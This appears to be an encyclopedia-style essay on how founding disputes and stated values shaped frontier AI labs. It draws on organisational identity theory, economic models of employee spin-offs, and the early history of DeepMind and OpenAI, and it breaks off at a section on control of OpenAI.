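# Founding disputes and stated values as sources of identity in frontier AI labs

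## What frontier AI labs are and what is meant by their identity

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a few exist, and several began when people left an earlier lab after a dispute over safety, mission or control. Their founders usually announced principles that were supposed to take priority over profit. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how far those disputes and principles shaped the companies, and about how much of the principles survives pressure from investors, rivals and customers.

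Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five labs at the frontier of computing power. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's hardware and finances. It measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Lab | Founding year | Parent organisation | Estimated capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Google, since 2014 | 1.58 million |
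| OpenAI | 2015 | None | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | 2021 | None | 1.19 million |
| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | SpaceX | 0.62 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Meta | 1.00 million |

The capacity figures are rough. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million because Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's narrow lead could easily be an artefact of these estimates.

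### What the labs do, and why it takes so much capital

Engineers train a model by feeding text, code and images through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A program changes these numbers in small steps to improve the network's predictions. Further training on human ratings and practice tasks enables the model to hold a conversation or carry out a job. The company then runs the finished model for its customers, which engineers call inference. Training and inference both need enormous numbers of specialised chips.

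Labs want more chips because researchers have found that models tend to improve predictably as their size, their training data and the computation used to train them grow together. They call these relationships scaling laws. A lab that believes in them always has a reason to buy more computing power, or "compute", and to fear that a rival will buy more first.

OpenAI's reported capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about seventeenfold over those two years, faster than its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A single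 one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front.

Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to finding out what works, through experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Someone who already knows what works could reproduce the result for much less, so people with that knowledge are unusually valuable to a new competitor.

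Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest labs as planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get their computing power from a parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, sometimes from a competitor's parent. Anthropic, for example, rents from both Google and SpaceX. An independent lab therefore depends from early in its life on outsiders who expect a return, whatever its founders believe.

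### AGI, AI safety and the case for building what one fears

Most of these labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers expect that AGI would improve itself until it could outwit humanity. AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. The field covers mundane failures as well as catastrophes, but concern about catastrophes drove the founding disputes. People in the field use the slang term "p(doom)" for the probability someone assigns to AI killing most or all of humanity.

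The line between safety research and product development is blurry. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao points out that several of OpenAI's commercial successes began as safety projects. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique makes a model better behaved and much easier to sell.

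Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used a historical comparison to explain why someone who fears a catastrophe would build the technology that might cause it. According to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of the journalist Kevin Roose's book on the AI industry, Amodei likens himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret, then drafted the letter that started the American bomb project because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By the same reasoning, Amodei's case for building AI is that someone will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, and that how dangerous it is depends partly on who builds it. Careful people should therefore be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and have some influence over other developers.

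The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that powerful AI is coming regardless. If that is true, abstaining achieves little. But each new lab also gives the others a reason to hurry, which safety researchers call "acceleration risk". A careful entrant might therefore help to bring about the race that justified its entry. Szilard's story can also be used against the argument: Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Szilard failed to stop the use of the American one. Hao also criticizes the motives on both sides. In her view, the people who want to slow AI down and the people who want to speed it up all believe that AGI is more or less inevitable and that they should control it.

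Other founders had different reasons. VandeHei describes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a scientist who had imagined AI being developed in a lab under the guidance of scientists and world leaders, but who is now in a commercial race. VandeHei portrays Sam Altman of OpenAI as a gifted salesman with an unshakable belief in scale, whose deeper purpose is unclear. That portrait relies heavily on former colleagues who fell out with Altman.

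Many early safety staff, especially at OpenAI, came out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its adherents rank problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are. They also multiply the size of an outcome by its probability, so even a small chance of human extinction can outweigh a large and certain benefit. By this reasoning, they count AI among the gravest risks, along with pandemics and nuclear war. Hao, a severe critic of the movement, cites estimates that effective altruist sources gave more than $100 million to AI safety research in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that per year over the previous seven years. One of the main donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Many people in the technology industry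 then stopped calling themselves effective altruists, but they kept the friendships, the vocabulary and the worry about AI.

### Central, distinctive and enduring

People who say that Anthropic "is" the safety lab or that OpenAI "has lost its soul" are making claims about organisational identity. The management scholars Stuart Albert and David Whetten gave the standard definition in 1985, describing an organisation's identity as what is central, distinctive and enduring about it. A trait can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other two.

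A feature is central if removing it would make people ask what the organisation is for. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a university, which changes its textbooks constantly but could not switch from liberal arts to vocational training without an upheaval. Hardly anyone would care if Anthropic changed chip suppliers, but if it closed its safety research, staff and customers would want to know what kind of company it had become.

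Whether a lab's values make it distinctive depends on its competitors. Anthropic's early claim was that it took the danger of AI more seriously than OpenAI did, and Hao describes the young company as emphasizing that contrast. A general promise to build AI safely would not have been distinctive, since OpenAI had a strong safety contingent from the beginning. An identity of this kind depends partly on the rival's behavior, and Anthropic's would weaken if OpenAI became more cautious.

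DeepMind kept its scientific ambition after its sale to Google, and Hassabis won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, the lab's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But the lab did not keep to his idea of working in seclusion and showing its work to the public only after solving the big problems.

Albert and Whetten also allowed for organisations with two identities, one resembling a church and the other a business, for instance. Sometimes every member holds both, and sometimes different groups hold different ones. Hao's account of OpenAI fits the second pattern, with some staff attached to the original nonprofit and others to the growing commercial arm. Albert and Whetten thought the leader of such an organisation ought to embody all its identities, since a leader who champions only one loses everyone else's confidence. This allows a somewhat kinder reading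 of the common complaint that Altman tells different people different things, though it doesn't settle whether he misled anyone. Hao reports that his more charitable colleagues saw him as doing the hard job of representing every faction.

The word "enduring" has drawn the most criticism. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argue that identity is fairly fluid, because members keep revising their idea of the organisation in response to how outsiders see it, and that this instability helps organisations change. Albert and Whetten had themselves expected identity to shift over an organisation's life. For AI labs, it is therefore useful to track the content of a value as well as its name, since a company can keep the word "safety" on its website for a decade while the commitments behind it become stricter or looser.

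### Do founders' choices last?

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they were founded, even long after conditions have changed. Later researchers named this effect imprinting and extended the idea to the choices of individual founders. One of the better tests comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994 and studied Silicon Valley technology firms that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees.

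*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes the first hundred firms. Interviewers asked founders whether they had started with an organisational model or blueprint in mind, and about two-thirds could describe one. The researchers sorted the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the firm (love, work or money), how the firm chose them, and how it controlled their work. In a "commitment" firm, for example, staff were meant to feel like family, managers hired for cultural fit, and colleagues oversaw one another's work. A "star" firm recruited elite staff and let them work with little supervision.

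For the 2006 study, Hannan and colleagues compared the founder's blueprint with that of the chief executive at the time of the interview, then followed the firms until June 2001. The two blueprints matched in 94 of 156 firms, or 60 percent, though another count in the same article has 49 percent of firms changing instead of 40. Of the 154 firms in the survival analysis, 28 failed. A changed blueprint was associated with roughly triple the failure rate among surviving firms (a coefficient of 1.18 in an exponential hazard model). Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the blueprint made no detectable difference.

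Changing blueprints was also associated with weaker stock market results. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed their blueprint under existing leadership grew in market value about 5 percent a month more slowly, a gap that compounds to nearly sixfold over three years. When an outsider had also taken over, the gap was nearer 3 percent a month. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original bargain break it. If they are right, this matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, where founders are still in charge. However, a changed blueprint did not significantly alter a firm's chances of going public.

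Twenty-eight failures is a small number, and founders were recalling their original intentions years later. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a firm in trouble might change how it manages people and then fail because of the original trouble. The researchers looked for factors that predicted a change of blueprint and found none beyond industry, revenue and age, which they had already controlled for. But Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs. The interviews also included cases where investors had pushed for tighter control when a firm was short of money, so it is less certain that changing blueprint caused the failures.

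The bigger limitation is that these firms differ from frontier labs. The study measured ideas about employment, not moral missions, and its firms were tiny compared with companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter. It builds on an older theory that ranks mission as the hardest feature of an organisation to change, but it didn't test that claim. The safest conclusion is that founding choices often persist and reversing them tends to be damaging, though a large minority of firms reversed them anyway.

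Changing a firm's employment model is expensive partly because people leave. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that such changes raised staff turnover in these young firms. People who joined on one understanding leave when it changes, and some start a competitor, which industry scholars call a spin-off.

### What founders believed, what they said, what the company does

People arguing about the labs often fail to distinguish between a founder's beliefs, the founder's public statements and the company's conduct. The Stanford researchers faced the same problem. Baron and colleagues cautioned that a founder's description of a firm might not match its employees' experience, and the later study deliberately classified founders' premises instead of their practices.

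Belief, statements and conduct require different evidence. Private messages, diaries and sworn testimony are evidence of belief, though witnesses have interests and memories shift. Statements are the easiest to establish because charters, essays and interviews are public. Some founders have also given their statements legal form by setting up public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Contracts, product releases, budgets and hiring are evidence of conduct.

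A mismatch between a founder's statements and conduct does not prove that the founder lied. The founder may have changed their mind, lost an argument with the board, or run short of money. Matching conduct does not prove sincerity either. Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which VandeHei treats as a clue to what he believes, but the gift was also a message to recruits. Anthropic's enormous spending on compute fits the belief that careful people must stay at the frontier, but it fits an ordinary wish to beat OpenAI just as well. To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to find cases where the stated value and the commercial interest conflicted and the company had to choose, preferably by making a sacrifice that an insincere company would have refused to make, which economists call a costly signal.

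## How disagreement inside a company produces a new one

Most employees who quit over a company's direction take a job elsewhere. But spin-offs make up a fifth or more of all new firms in many innovative industries, and they are common outside high technology too. The International Growth Centre's *Employee Spinoffs and the Formation of Teams* reports that they made up one-sixth to one-third of new firms in Brazil's formal private sector between 1995 and 2001, depending on the definition.

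*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) proposes that founders leave because they honestly disagree with their colleagues about what the company should do. Economists had offered three other explanations: employees hide good ideas from their employers, employers turn down ideas that would eat into existing sales or lie outside the firm's expertise, or employees simply learn the trade and set up for themselves. The paper finds all three inadequate. The employers of the leading spin-off founders often knew exactly what the idea was. An employee who understood a sound commercial reason for a refusal would hardly have been as frustrated as these founders were, and one who had merely learned the trade would have copied the parent company instead of pursuing what it had rejected.

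### The decision to leave

In their model a company has to choose a strategy, which they write as a number, x. There is a best choice, θ, but nobody knows what it is. The company is worth

A − (x − θ)²

where A is its value under a perfect strategy. Because the error is squared, small mistakes cost little and large ones cost a lot.

The managers begin with the same opinion, since like-minded people tend to found firms together. Over time, each sees different evidence about θ and honestly tells the others what they now believe. The company then adopts an average of their opinions, weighted by each manager's influence.

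Take a manager whose own best estimate is m, with some remaining uncertainty, s (the variance of his estimate). He expects the company to be worth A − s − (m − x)². A new firm that followed his opinion would be worth A − s, minus the cost k of setting it up. He therefore leaves as soon as

(m − x)² ≥ k

The uncertainty cancels out, so only the size of the disagreement matters. If a manager thinks the right number is 7 and the company has chosen 4, he expects the mistake to cost 9, and he leaves if starting a new firm costs 9 or less. A patient manager would wait somewhat longer, because next month's evidence might resolve the disagreement. Klepper and Thompson leave out the value of waiting to keep the mathematics manageable.

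### Why fully rational managers would not split

It is surprisingly hard to keep the managers in such a model disagreeing. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same beliefs, update them correctly and know each other's conclusions must reach the same conclusion. When two equally well-informed colleagues disagree, each one's opinion is evidence against the other's. Later theorists showed that two such people will reach agreement just by exchanging opinions back and forth.

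Klepper and Thompson escape this result by letting each manager treat his own evidence as better than everyone else's. They call this "solipsism" and measure it with a number, β, which is how many times as much weight he gives to a piece of his own evidence as to a colleague's. The disagreement then works out as

m − x = c(β − 1)(e − ē)

where e is the average of his own evidence, ē is the average of everyone's evidence weighted by influence, and c is a positive number that depends on things like how long the managers have been learning. If β is 1, the disagreement is always zero. Ordinary overconfidence, in the sense of trusting everybody's evidence too much, makes an existing disagreement bigger but cannot start one.

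The other possible explanation is that the managers started with different beliefs. Klepper and Thompson reject it, arguing that people who found a firm together probably think alike. That argument seems less convincing for an AI lab. Two researchers can agree about every test result so far even if they started with very different views of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and little of the evidence they collect at work will settle that question.

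### Which companies split, and when

The formula implies that spin-offs should be rare at very young companies and at old ones. At first there is no evidence to disagree about, so c is close to zero. Later c grows, but everyone's evidence converges on the truth and e − ē shrinks. The risk of a spin-off therefore rises and then falls. In the car and laser industries, it peaked when the parent company was about 14 years old. The eventual fall depends on θ staying constant, which is doubtful in an industry where each generation of models changes which strategy is sensible.

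Splits are also more likely when the right strategy is very uncertain, when founding a firm is cheap, and when the dissenter has little influence. The last condition helps explain why spin-offs cluster around acquisitions and the arrival of outside chief executives, which is one of the firmer findings in the field. After such a change, a manager who had accepted the old compromise loses influence, and the company's strategy moves further from the one he prefers.

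The law also affects how easily employees can leave to start a rival company. As Klepper and Thompson report, Stuart and Sorenson found that acquisitions and stock market listings of biotech companies led to more start-ups nearby only in states that restrict noncompete agreements. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most of these agreements.

The 2005 model predicted that better companies would have fewer spin-offs, but they have more. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) fixes this by changing who is mistaken. In the revised model, some companies have one manager with better information than his colleagues, who cannot tell. They treat his evidence like anyone else's, while he correctly gives it more weight. He makes the company better while he stays, and he is the only one who would ever leave to found another,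 so good companies have more spin-offs. The revised model also fits the other known patterns, but Klepper and Thompson built it with those patterns in front of them, so the fit is less impressive than a successful forecast.

In the first version, the dissenter overrates himself and his new firm starts out worse, on average, than the one he left, while in the second he is right to trust himself and his firm starts out better. The departure looks the same from outside in both cases, so talented people quitting a lab over its strategy is poor evidence that they had the better strategy. Survival rates in the car industry slightly favour the first version, since 9 percent of spin-offs lasted 20 years, compared with 26 percent of their parents. But this comparison is biased towards parents, because a company has to survive for a while before anyone can leave it to start another.

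### Cars, chips and lasers

The 2005 article collects counts from several industries.

| Industry | Period | New firms | Share that were spin-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | 1895–1966 | 725 | 20% |
| Lasers | 1961–1994 | 465 | 15% (69 firms) |
| Disk drives | 1977–1997 | 153 | 26% |

(The article gives 17 percent for lasers, but 69 out of 465 is 15.)

The case histories are better evidence about motive. Of the thirteen car spin-offs that produced leading makes, nine began when senior engineers or managers disagreed with the parent company about what cars to build or how to run the firm. Olds Motor Works, an early leader, lost several groups this way. Its head, Ransom Olds, clashed with his main backer, Samuel Smith, over whether to build larger cars and whether to work on reducing defects. Olds lost, and in 1904 he founded Reo. Two years later the sales chief and the chief engineer left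 after the Smith family, at the last minute, withdrew support for a four-cylinder car the two men had proposed.

The laser industry shows a similar pattern. In five of eight illustrative cases, the founders left to develop a technology they had worked on at the parent company, which had chosen not to develop it. Spectra-Physics, for example, studied how to miniaturise a laser used in scanners and decided against it. A research manager on the project disagreed, left, and co-founded Uniphase, whose work led to the hand-held scanner.

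In semiconductors, the quarrels were more often about management than technology. Klepper and Thompson list 13 leading Silicon Valley spin-offs between 1957 and 1986. Strategic disagreement played a part in five, seven came mainly from conflict with management, often after an acquisition or the hiring of an outside chief executive, and one came from personal tensions. Eight employees of an earlier firm founded Fairchild Semiconductor after their own dispute, and Fairchild went on to produce 24 spin-offs. Two groups left in 1961 because its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of the integrated circuit. Moore, frustrated himself, left in 1968 to co-found Intel, which later had six spin-offs.

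These are mostly the successful cases, and much of the testimony comes from founders, who have reason to remember their old bosses as short-sighted. In *Spin-offs*, Cabral and Wang (2010) suggest a rival explanation that requires no disagreement, in which people leave either because they discover that they would make good entrepreneurs or because they discover that their employer is going to fail. Their data cover 776 American car makers, 17.7 percent of them spin-offs. They estimate that about 14.5 percent of spin-offs died in a given year, compared with 17.8 percent of other firms. For parent firms outside the top rank, having a spin-off was associated with a rise in the yearly death rate from about 20 percent to nearly 38 percent. Top firms showed no such association.

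That is roughly what we would expect if talented people were leaving and weak firms were collapsing, whatever anyone thought about strategy. *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* (Babina and Howell, 2018) also found that corporate research spending causes more employees to leave and start companies. A lab that spends billions of dollars on research should therefore expect some spin-offs even if everyone gets along. The histories help separate these explanations better than the statistics do, at least where they show that an employer considered an idea and rejected it before its champion resigned.

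### Leaving in order to carry on

*Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) points out that people often leave to continue something the parent company is giving up, rather than to pursue a new idea. In the paper's model, a team of managers uses one technology and is considering a switch to another, whose value nobody knows. If the company stays with the old technology, a manager who believes in the new one may leave to adopt it. If the company switches, a manager who thinks this is a mistake may leave and invest his own money in continuing with the old one.

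Xerox abandoned helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, and some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome to keep making them. When bankers took control of General Motors and dropped its work on a small car, the ousted founder, William Durant, pursued the idea at Chevrolet.

This variant suits disputes over mission better in one respect. People who leave over a mission usually say that the organisation has changed and they have not. If they are right, departures should follow visible changes of direction, such as a new owner or a new source of money, which an outsider can check. The check matters because a new company benefits from claiming to be the true heir whether or not the claim is accurate. For the Amodei group, which left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic, the answer depends largely on what one takes OpenAI's original mission to have been.

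Thompson and Chen's account fits AI labs poorly in other respects. The managers they describe disagree about which technology is worth more. Someone attached to a mission may want to continue it even after conceding that the alternative is worth more. People who leave an AI lab over its mission generally keep building the same kind of technology. They want to preserve a set of priorities about how to use it.

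### Voice before exit

People who dislike a company's decision can resign, or they can stay and try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to an organisation's decline exit and voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first and the organisation loses its best critics.

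In Klepper and Thompson's model, managers exercise voice automatically, since each opinion enters the company's average, and they exit when voice has achieved too little. Real employees have to make an effort to be heard. Lee, Shah and Agarwal (2024), in *Spinning an entrepreneurial career*, interviewed founders of disk-drive companies and reconstructed the careers of 21. Ten had left their employer partly over what the researchers call organisational misalignment, which covers strategic disagreements, bureaucracy, personal or ethical friction and unfair treatment. Nearly all of these ten had first tried to change the company from inside by arguing and collecting data. Many lost some standing with their managers as a result, and a few lost their jobs. Because the study sampled founders, it leaves out employees who protested but never started a company.

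Nine of the ten built a successful first company, defined as one that made and sold a product at scale. Only one of the other eleven founders did. The sample is small, though, and the interviews took place in 2011, decades after many of the events. Founders whose companies did well may also find it easier to remember leaving on principle. All 21 mentioned the business opportunity, so disagreement was not the only reason for any of them.

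The nine successful dissenters said they had organised their companies to avoid the faults of the companies they had left. Seven, for example, mentioned giving employees shares, and five mentioned encouraging them to voice their ideas. One recalled that before they had any funding, he and his co-founders had each written down their most important values as homework. The list ended up on the wall and on the coffee cups. A spin-off's stated values can thus reflect fairly directly what its founders disliked about their previous employer.

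In the 2005 model, a dissenter can instantly assemble a team that shares his opinion exactly. *Jewels in the Crown* (2019), by Sonali Shah, Rajshree Agarwal and Raj Echambadi, examines how founding teams actually form. In Northeastern University's *Here’s what inspires technology entrepreneurs, and why their startups succeed*, Echambadi says the process begins with a ringleader who feels a need to create something. In his view, people moved because of other people, never because of the idea, and while frustration might trigger a resignation, it wasn't what ultimately drove the new company. This is hard to reconcile with Klepper and Thompson's theory. It also suggests caution when a group leaves a lab together and gives a single reason, because the ringleader may have disagreed over strategy while some of the others mainly wanted to keep working with the ringleader.

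### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. A manager owns 5 percent of a company that he values at 100, so his stake is worth 5. He believes a new firm following his own strategy would be worth 160, and his 30 percent share of it would be worth 48. If founding it costs him 20 in lost salary, savings and trouble, leaving is worth 48 − 20 = 28 to him and he goes. If it costs him 50, leaving is worth −2 and he stays.

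The ownership shares are an addition to Klepper and Thompson's theory, in which managers care about the value of the whole firm rather than their share of it. By that standard the new firm is better by 60, and the manager would leave even if leaving cost 50.

The shares also make his motives harder to read. Suppose he agreed with his colleagues and valued both firms at 100. His 30 percent of the new firm would be worth 30, so if leaving cost him 20, he would still end up with 10, compared with 5 if he stayed. The disagreement changes his decision only when the cost is between 25 and 43, since he would leave anyway at a lower cost and stay anyway at a higher one. An observer would need to know roughly what leaving cost him before concluding that he left over strategy.

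### Conscience, distrust and other people's money

Everyone in Klepper and Thompson's model wants a valuable company, and they disagree only about how to get it. Part of a dispute over AI safety fits that description, since people can disagree about how likely an AI model is to cause harm just as they disagree about how well a car will sell. But someone who thinks the company is doing something wrong might leave for a venture he expects to be worth less, or for none at all, because his objection is not a forecast of the company's value. One can add this to the example by subtracting 10 from the value of staying to represent the manager's conscience. Staying is then worth −5, and he leaves even when founding a firm costs 50. A large enough figure for conscience can explain any departure, so the figure needs some support besides the departure itself.

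Klepper and Thompson also assume that managers act in good faith, and in the later version they explicitly set aside the possibility that someone misleads his colleagues to get his way. Disputes inside companies are often about this kind of deception. An employee who suspects the chief executive of shading the truth has good reason to discount what he hears, so even perfectly rational people who started with the same beliefs can come to disagree strongly. Distrust can therefore cause the disagreement that solipsism causes in the model, even if nobody overrates his own judgement.

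The model has a single cost, k, which the dissenter compares with what he expects to gain. In practice, few founders in cars or semiconductors could finance their own firms. They turned to suppliers, customers, relatives, people already in the industry and, in semiconductors, venture capitalists. Suppose an investor covers 30 of the manager's 50 and takes a third of his shares in return. The manager is left with 20 percent of 160, or 32, and a cost of 20. Leaving is now worth 12, so he goes, even though the disagreement hasn't changed.

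A frontier lab costs billions of dollars, so an investor's opinion of the dissenters may matter more than the strength of their objections. Dissenters who want the industry to slow down will find it harder to start a lab than those whose plans promise a return. The investor also gains a say in the next disagreement. Ransom Olds, for example, gave up control of his car company to get Samuel Smith's money.

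## The founding of OpenAI and the dispute over who would control it

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). They tried to avoid losing control the way Ransom Olds had. DeepMind had raised only about £2 million from early investors, including £1.4 million from the technology investor Peter Thiel, and Google could supply cash and computing power.

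According to 9to5Google, which drew on Hodson's article, DeepMind's founders obtained an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created. Hodson's source for the contract was an anonymous person familiar with the deal.

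Outsiders learned very little about the board. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on it, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was internal and progressing well. The board might still have restrained Google in secret, but outsiders could not check, and its main power concerned a technology that did not yet exist.

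The founders kept seeking greater independence and negotiated with Google for years, until Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to The Verge's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, one of their proposals was to give the lab a nonprofit's legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, also mentions a partial spin-out, and reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google was covering the lab's large losses, which probably weakened the founders' bargaining position.

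DeepMind's independence came into question again in August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis without the title of chief executive. He reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Engineers interviewed for Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) feared that the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

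### "Someone other than Google"

Of OpenAI's four main founders, only the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever came from Google. The others were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator; and Greg Brockman, a software engineer. The founders were mostly reacting to Google as outsiders, so OpenAI was not a spin-off in the usual sense.

Much of the evidence about the founders' thinking is correspondence that OpenAI published in its own defence or that emerged from Musk's later lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this correspondence. The record is incomplete, because people with a case to make chose some of what became public and the founders did a lot of their bargaining on calls and in meetings.

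On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Amodei's case for Anthropic starts from the same premise. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn something like start-up pay.

Musk also had a personal quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the rivalry at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, which Page attended. Page considered it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk reacted badly to that view. But Altman had proposed the new lab well before the party, so nothing that happened there can have started the project.

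Hassabis hoped instead to make AI safe by gathering the best developers into one team, which would have no rival to race against. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, quotes Mallaby on a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard the lab's plans there and then backed a competitor. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

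Musk thought the single team was the danger, and wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Both men had identified a real problem, but Hassabis's solution concentrates power and Musk's creates a race.

Altman's first plan for OpenAI also concentrated power. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

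### The public announcement and the private emails

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the statement that introduced the lab on 11 December 2015. The statement described a nonprofit working for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words and listed Musk, Altman, Hoffman and Thiel among the backers, which meant that Thiel had now supported both labs.

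Musk largely drafted the mission, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. Three days before the announcement, he sent Altman an opening passage and explained that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Both his draft and Altman's revision promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". The public statement was more cautious on this point because it included the word "safely", which neither draft did.

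Musk was less attached to the nonprofit form. In November 2015 he told Altman that the proposed structure didn't seem optimal, partly because paying staff in Y Combinator stock would confuse their incentives. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) begins its case against him with this email. The email is good evidence that he had considered other structures, but we can infer little from it about what he thought he was funding once the founders settled on a nonprofit.

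The $1 billion in the headlines was chosen partly for presentation. Musk wanted to announce far more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) simply describes Musk as having pledged $1 billion. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting two years after the announcement, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash and that people named on the website had given nothing.

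OpenAI did not need to make a profit, but it still had to compete for researchers. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counteroffers. The founders raised the team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked everyone to promise to ignore other offers. The lab also needed computing power, and in 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotional requirement.

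The founders' private view of openness was more qualified than the lab's name suggested. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever wrote that the "open" meant everyone should benefit and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

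The founders did not entirely hide their reservations about openness, though Sutskever's email makes it sound like a recruiting pitch. That March, Brockman prepared an answer for a fact checker at Wired. He explained that OpenAI might not always share potentially dangerous technology immediately, but he didn't mention recruitment.

### The money problem

In early 2016 Sutskever thought that good ideas mattered more than large clusters of chips, but by June 2017 he had changed his mind. He told Musk that engineers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. Good ideas alone were no longer enough for a university lab or a modest nonprofit to keep up.

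In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware, about a quarter of what one large data centre costs today.

After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That evening, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event".

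### The fight over control

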